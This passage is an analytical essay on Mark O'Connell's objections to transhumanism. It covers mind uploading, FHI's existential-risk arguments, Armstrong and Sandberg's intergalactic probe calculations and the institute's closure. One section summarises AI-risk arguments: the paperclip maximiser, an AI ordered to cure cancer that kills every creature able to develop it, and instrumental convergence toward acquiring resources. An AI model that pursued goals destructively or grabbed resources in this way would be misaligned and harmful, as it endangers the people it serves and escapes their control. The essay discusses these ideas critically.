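O'Connell thought about uploading at length only after he met Randal Koene in San Francisco, and his objections are mostly to the idea in general rather than to anything Sandberg told him. One is that transhumanists have mistaken a metaphor for the mind for a discovery about it. He pointed out to The Millions that people tend to describe the mind in terms of the latest technology. In the Renaissance it was clockwork, and in Victorian times it was the steam engine, which is why psychoanalysis is full of talk about pressure and release. On this view, the computer is only the most recent of these metaphors. He told Next Big Idea Club that transhumanism comes partly from "over-identification with the computer".

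The history is a good reason for suspicion, but not a refutation. Sandberg and Bostrom need only assume that a computer can work out what the brain's parts will do next, which is a much weaker claim than that the brain is organised like a computer. Computers can do this for weather and bridges, though neither is organised like a computer.

O'Connell could answer that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. The philosopher David Chalmers takes up this example in *Mind Uploading* (2014). Some properties, such as being wet, depend on what a thing is made of. Others, such as being a computer, depend only on how its parts are organised, so a simulated computer really is a computer. Whether a simulated brain would be conscious depends on which kind of property consciousness is.

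Chalmers argues for organisation by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond to every signal in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappears, it must either vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or an even smaller part, must have ended it, which is very hard to believe. If it fades, the person will at some point have lost most of their experience, perhaps including all experience of colour, and still sincerely insist that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds that implausible too, and concludes that consciousness most likely remains throughout.

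This is the best reply to O'Connell, but it assumes that the artificial parts are perfect, and nobody can yet make such a part even for a worm. It also shows only that the alternatives are strange. Someone who thinks consciousness is essentially biological can accept the strangeness and say that people would be that badly wrong about themselves. As Chalmers admits, no one has a "consciousness meter" to settle it.

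In a passage quoted by the Dublin Review of Books, O'Connell also sees a paradox in uploaders being strict materialists who treat mind and matter as separable. The paradox is weaker than it sounds, because an uploaded mind would still depend on matter, in this case a great many computer chips. Similarly, a tune can move from a piano to a violin, but nobody concludes that it could exist without any instrument.

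O'Connell's stronger point is that brains constantly reorganise themselves in response to experience. A scan captures one moment, and a model fixed at that moment would hardly be a person. Sandberg and Bostrom accept this, since their standard for a human emulation includes a full capacity to learn. But they would have to get the rules of learning from a source other than the scan.

### What a simulated body could provide

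O'Connell's most personal objection concerns his family. He told the Pittsburgh implanters that his love for his son was largely a bodily experience of the boy's small shoulder bones and soft neck. O'Reilly's review, *To Be a Machine*, quotes the end of the uploading chapter, where O'Connell realises that he never loved his wife and child more than "when I thought of them as mammals".

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap provides for a simulated body. If an emulation can be conscious at all, and its simulated arms send the right signals, it could feel the weight of a child. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a convincing body and surroundings would take only a tiny share of the computing power that the brain needs. They acknowledged that no one had simulated smell or taste for virtual reality, and that a believable meal might require detailed physics of the inside of the mouth. They also distinguished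 an "adequate" environment, good enough for testing, from a convincing one, and expected that a human would probably find a merely adequate world confining.

The simulated body addresses O'Connell's point about sensation, but doesn't fully address his point about love. He is moved partly by his son's fragility, and a simulated child with a backup copy isn't fragile in that way, however soft the neck feels. Whether love needs that danger is a question about values that can't be settled by better engineering. Still, parents don't usually love their children less when medicine makes them safer.

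### Worse than death, or just death

O'Connell told The Millions that to be "disembodied information in the cloud" seemed to him "a fate literally worse than death". To Next Big Idea Club he described the prospect as floating through the universe and gathering all possible knowledge, and said, "You might as well be dead". Some people in his book do want this, including one who hopes to become a system of information-seeking nodes spread across the universe. But his objection does not apply to the roadmap, because an emulated person with a body, a room and other people to talk to would not be disembodied in any sense that mattered to them.

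O'Connell makes a different complaint in a line that the Los Angeles Review of Books quotes, saying he could hardly see the implanters' "final liberation" as "anything other than annihilation". Annihilation would leave nobody to suffer a fate worse than death. This worry is the more serious one for Sandberg, and a simulated body would not remove it.

Chalmers gives the argument that uploading that destroys the brain would be death, followed by the creation of someone very similar. Suppose a scanner copies a man called Dave without harming him. The biological Dave still has the house and the friends, and the digital Dave seems to be a copy. If the digital Dave is only a copy while the original is alive, it is hard to see how killing the original could turn the copy into him.

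Chalmers also gives an argument that a person could survive uploading. Suppose surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months, until he is fully digital. It would be odd to pick a month in which Dave died. If he survives that, he should survive the same process in a day or a minute, and it isn't obvious why doing it all at once should be different. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before an upload that destroyed his brain. He is confident that gradual replacement is the safest method, and reasonably confident that a person would survive it. Other philosophers are also divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that asked about a teleporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, 38 per cent leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death.

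Chalmers therefore supports Sandberg's preference for gradual change, though for a different reason, and he is least sure about the slicing method at the centre of the roadmap. Cryonics would probably leave Sandberg with that method, unless future doctors could revive his brain first and then replace it slowly. He would have much less to lose by then than a healthy man who walks into a scanner, since he would already be dead and would wake up if the optimists are right. But if doctors could have revived his brain, slicing it would destroy that better chance, so Chalmers suggests that people who sign up for cryonics should think about what instructions to leave.

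## Existential risk, the far future and the end of the institute

FHI's case for worrying about extinction depends partly on how many people could live in the future, and uploading would raise that number. Minds that run on computers need energy but not farmland or air, so they could live in enormous numbers in places where humans can't.

### Counting future people

The basic idea is older than the institute. According to The New York Review of Books, Jonathan Schell and Carl Sagan both saw that a nuclear war could kill everyone alive and also prevent countless future generations from existing. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and might last for millions or billions more, so Schell called extinction "a death in the cradle".

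Bostrom turned this into a calculation in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", which Sandberg calls foundational. The paper assumes that an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, no matter who has it or when. If so, humanity loses a vast number of possible lives for every year it delays settling the stars. But even a delay of ten million years would lose less than one per cent of a future that lasted billions of years, while extinction would eliminate all of it. Someone who accepts this assumption should therefore care much more about safety than about speed.

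In *TESCREALism*, Sirius quotes the critic Émile Torres on an example in which Bostrom assumes a one per cent chance of 10⁵² digital lives. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by even a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10²⁰ human lives. Multiplying the quoted figures actually gives 10³⁰, ten billion times more, and it is a little unnerving that so large a discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

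In *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, a podcast interview with the philosopher David Thorstad, the hosts ask whether estimates of future population should come from the universe's capacity or from ordinary demography. Nobody would predict Ireland's population by calculating how many people could fit on the island. Bostrom can reply that he assumes only a one per cent chance, but that figure is also a guess, and his result depends on it.

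### Six hours of sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) tried to work out how far a civilisation could spread. Their subject was the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that intelligent life seems likely to arise in a universe so large and old, yet nobody has seen any sign of aliens. If travel between galaxies is easy, the absence of aliens is even more puzzling, because they could have come from other galaxies as well as our own.

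Armstrong and Sandberg used only known physics and assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that occurs in nature and automate any task. An acorn can weigh as little as a gram, and it builds a tree that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore thought it reasonable to imagine a 30-gram machine, with an AI and small mechanical arms, that could land on an asteroid and build whatever it needed, including copies of itself.

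The energy would come from the sun, and the collectors would be made from Mercury. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. Machines use the power to dig up rock and throw it into space, where other machines turn it into more solar collectors, which send power back for more digging. Each cycle takes five years. Because the growth is exponential, Mercury would be gone in a little over 31 years, and most of it would disappear in the last four.

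Electromagnetic guns would then fire the probes straight at their target galaxies. This is far more efficient than launching them by rocket, because a rocket has to accelerate its own fuel. Each probe still needs a rocket to slow down when it arrives, and the type of rocket limits how fast the probe can travel.

| Rocket for slowing down | Mass of each probe | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Number of probes | Time to collect the launch energy |
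|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 1.52 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the title come from the fusion case. The sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors capture a third of this and the guns pass on half of that, which leaves about 6.3 × 10²⁵ joules a second for the probes. The fusion launch needs 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules, which would take about 21,600 seconds, or six hours, to supply. The journeys would take far longer, up to billions of years for the most distant galaxies.

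The times in the table also depend on the payload weighing 30 grams. With a 500-tonne payload, the weight of a self-copying probe that an engineer designed in 1980, the six hours become 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider even that trivial on a cosmic scale.

They say the weakest parts of the plan are the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. A fusion rocket that had to stop from 99 per cent of light speed would weigh more than a billion tonnes. At that speed a speck of dust can destroy a probe. They calculate that about 31 probes must set out for one to reach the farthest galaxies, which they round up to 40. The number of probes needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so by their formula ten times as much dust would mean sending roughly 700 trillion to each of those galaxies.

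They don't predict that anyone will do this. They imagine a President of the Solar System announcing, "Everyone turn off their virtual reality sets for six hours", and say that a civilisation spread over a few stars could power the launch with spare energy. One determined group could do it without everyone else's agreement.

Looking backwards, they find that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached Earth from more than 2.5 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago, but none seems to have come. If that is because humans are alone, the reachable universe is empty and available, and they end the paper by saying that people may have a much greater duty to protect the future than they normally recognise. This connects the paper to Bostrom's argument, but it gives only an upper limit, because the number of galaxies that probes could reach is little guide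 to how many people will ever live in them.

### The AI danger in O'Connell's book

The probes and the energy budget come from Armstrong and Sandberg's paper and don't appear in O'Connell's account of existential risk, at least in the version he adapted for Slate. There, he defines existential risk as "absolute annihilation of the species", which leaves out the half of FHI's definition that makes the size of the future matter, the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The cosmic ambitions in the book belong to other people, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil. O'Connell told Gaffney that Kurzweil looks at the stars, sees energy going to waste and wants to turn the universe into a computer.

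O'Connell takes the case for AI risk mainly from Nate Soares and Stuart Russell in Berkeley. FHI is present in the background through Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the only book on Soares's desk. O'Connell retells the book's best-known example, in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole planet into paperclips and paperclip factories.

Russell illustrated the problem with the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, including his food and his child. He said the danger is that people fail to say precisely what they want, so a machine could cause harm without rebelling. An AI ordered to eliminate cancer might kill every creature that could develop it, because that is the surest method.

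FHI's researchers had set out the reasoning behind such stories in two claims, which Sandberg summarises. The "orthogonality thesis" holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. According to the "instrumental convergence thesis", systems with very different goals will tend to share some dangerous behaviours, such as acquiring resources, which help with nearly any goal. If both claims are true, a system could be dangerous without hating anyone. Neither claim shows when anyone will build such a system, or that engineers can't make it safe.

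Soares was much more certain. He told O'Connell that AI was "the shit that's going to kill me", along with everyone else, and that fewer than ten people in the world were working full-time on preventing it. If Soares is right, AI will kill people who are alive now, which is bad enough without counting the descendants they might have had in other galaxies.

### People who don't exist yet

O'Connell told Penguin Random House that transhumanists weren't very worried about present problems such as climate change, because plenty of people were already working on it and it wouldn't kill everyone. He said they gave people not yet born as much weight as the living. He found it strange to put future people ahead of those "living and suffering now", and hard to care about people born in a hundred years' time, though he added that this might be "morally a bit dubious".

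One reply is that preventing extinction also protects people who are alive today. With about eight billion people alive, reducing by a tenth of a percentage point the chance that a catastrophe kills them all would save eight million lives on average. Some of the work also has an obvious practical use. Sandberg joined the board of ALLFED, a non-profit that tries to make the world's food supply able to survive the largest disasters.

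This reply, however, removes the overwhelming priority that 10⁵² future lives would give to preventing extinction. If only the living count, a project to prevent extinction has to compete with vaccines and malaria nets on ordinary terms, and its supporters must show that it lowers the risk.

O'Connell's own fears also make his position hard to maintain. He told Gaffney that he couldn't think about the future beyond the coming effects of climate change, and many of the people who will suffer those effects haven't been born yet. Finding it hard to care about them reflects the limits of human sympathy, but it doesn't show that their suffering matters less.

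His position would be stronger if he separated future people from merely possible ones. Unless humanity goes extinct, people will be born in the next century, and a hotter planet will hurt them. If humanity dies out first, the people who would have lived later never exist, so nobody misses the life they might have had. Someone can consistently care about the children of 2126 and feel no duty to ensure that trillions more people exist. Bostrom's argument depends on such a duty, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one.

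The argument also depends on the future being good. O'Connell told VICE that he was so worried by the transhumanists' best-case scenario, which seemed to him "completely hellish", that he couldn't get round to worrying about the worst. This is mostly a matter of taste, and people who grew up with uploading might feel differently. But if he were right about what those lives would be like, 10⁵² of them would make things worse.

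### Saved by good code

O'Connell's other objection concerns the people who hold the theory. Soares had told him that without "people like us" the "default path" led to doom. The phrase "default path" stayed with O'Connell, who learned that programmers use it for the places where a computer looks for a program to run. He decided that Soares's account was just the sort of apocalypse and salvation that a programmer would imagine. In his interview with Gaffney, he connected it with Silicon Valley's belief that an app can change the world. In this view, only technologists can do anything about whether technology damns people or saves them.

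Later critics have made similar points. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes AI researchers' bold predictions partly to their worldviews and partly to the temptation to exploit the turmoil around AI. In *Book Bites* (2019), a review of O'Connell's book, the Future Cities Project observes that many of the warnings come from people who revere the technology, and asks who will benefit from it.

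These are good reasons to want evidence from people with less at stake, but they don't refute the theory. A doctor who warns of an epidemic is also describing a disaster that makes doctors important, but the epidemic may still be real. O'Connell gave an even better example when he told Next Big Idea Club that people's visions of the apocalypse follow their ideology. He said that his own, in which capitalism destroys the world through climate change, was "completely consistent" with his politics, but he clearly doesn't think this makes climate change a fantasy.

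The objection also applies more to Soares than to FHI. The institute's researchers came to think that a technical solution might not be enough, because governments and companies would still have to use it. In 2017, Allan Dafoe joined FHI to set up an AI governance programme, which became the institute's largest team. O'Connell could fairly reply that the people advising governments still came from a small, self-selected circle.

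That circle was gaining influence. In 2015, The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* described an argument about AI on blogs and in the popular press, outside peer-reviewed journals. By the early 2020s, several FHI researchers had spoken to the British parliament and Dafoe had addressed a European Parliament subcommittee. At the United Nations in 2021, Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by FHI's Toby Ord.

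The work also reached the companies that build AI. After a period at FHI, Jan Leike helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Ough says every major language model now uses. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers like the ones those people preferred. This partly solves the Midas problem, since nobody has to write the wish down exactly, but people can still prefer a wrong answer.

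### How the institute closed

In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, at the time the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring or raising funds. Much of the grant remained unspent, and researchers left as their contracts ended.

In his final report on the institute, Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Staff had a joke unit of effort, the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

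Ough heard similar complaints from former staff, but he also found people who partly blamed FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had once worked there, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments, and once left the faculty paying the bills for a visitor's SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran a programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought this set the institute back by about a year.

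In January 2023 Sandberg posted an apology on Twitter on Bostrom's behalf for a 1996 email to the Extropians' mailing list, in which Bostrom had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. Bostrom said he completely repudiated the email. The university suspended him while it investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Some of his staff thought the apology insensitive, and one former member told Ough that the affair had further damaged FHI's reputation.

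In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. In its public statement, Oxford says only that it regularly considers the best structures for research and recognises FHI's "important contribution".

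These accounts can be reconciled, since slow rules and an institute that disliked following them would each produce a great many emails. Ough points out that the Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventional group, had so far survived in the same faculty, which suggests that the rules alone didn't cause FHI's closure. The faculty's side of the story is still largely missing because its chair declined to comment. Ord called the end "overdetermined" in a eulogy at an Oxford pub.

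### Sandberg and O'Connell afterwards

Sandberg joined the newly founded Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. In November 2024, Ough reported that Sandberg would soon publish *Grand Futures*, a reputedly gigantic book about the physical limits on what advanced civilisations can achieve. The book grew out of a programme Sandberg had begun in FHI's last years.

He had also returned to the missing aliens in 2018, when he, Ord and the engineer Eric Drexler argued that the Fermi paradox comes largely from treating very uncertain numbers as if they were known. Researchers often estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. If they use a single best guess for each factor, they can get a crowded galaxy, but using the whole range of plausible values, some of them extremely small, gives a substantial chance of an empty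 one. In his blog post *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg says only that humans could be alone. This weakens the puzzle behind *Eternity in six hours* but does not affect its launch calculations.

Sandberg claims less about AI in his final report than he might have. He writes that progress in the 2010s vindicated the institute's early interest "to some extent", and that progress in the 2020s perhaps did so even more. This is fair, since FHI took fast progress seriously when most mainstream thinkers did not. But more capable machines are not proof that machines will kill everyone, and he doesn't say that they are. He is also wary of forecasts. FHI helped start the practice of surveying AI experts about the future, and it mainly learned that they disagreed.

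O'Connell had expected a different kind of damage from AI. In 2017 he told The Millions that it would replace huge numbers of workers and that he saw no politician trying to prevent this. He told VICE that he worried about what his three-year-old son would do for a living, though climate change frightened him more. His next book, *Notes from an Apocalypse*, was about people who expect civilisation to collapse. According to The Paris Review's *How to Survive the End of the World* (2020), he visited survivalists and people determined to colonise Mars. Armstrong and Sandberg had given much the same reason for a civilisation to spread out, that a disaster in one place couldn't then destroy all of it.
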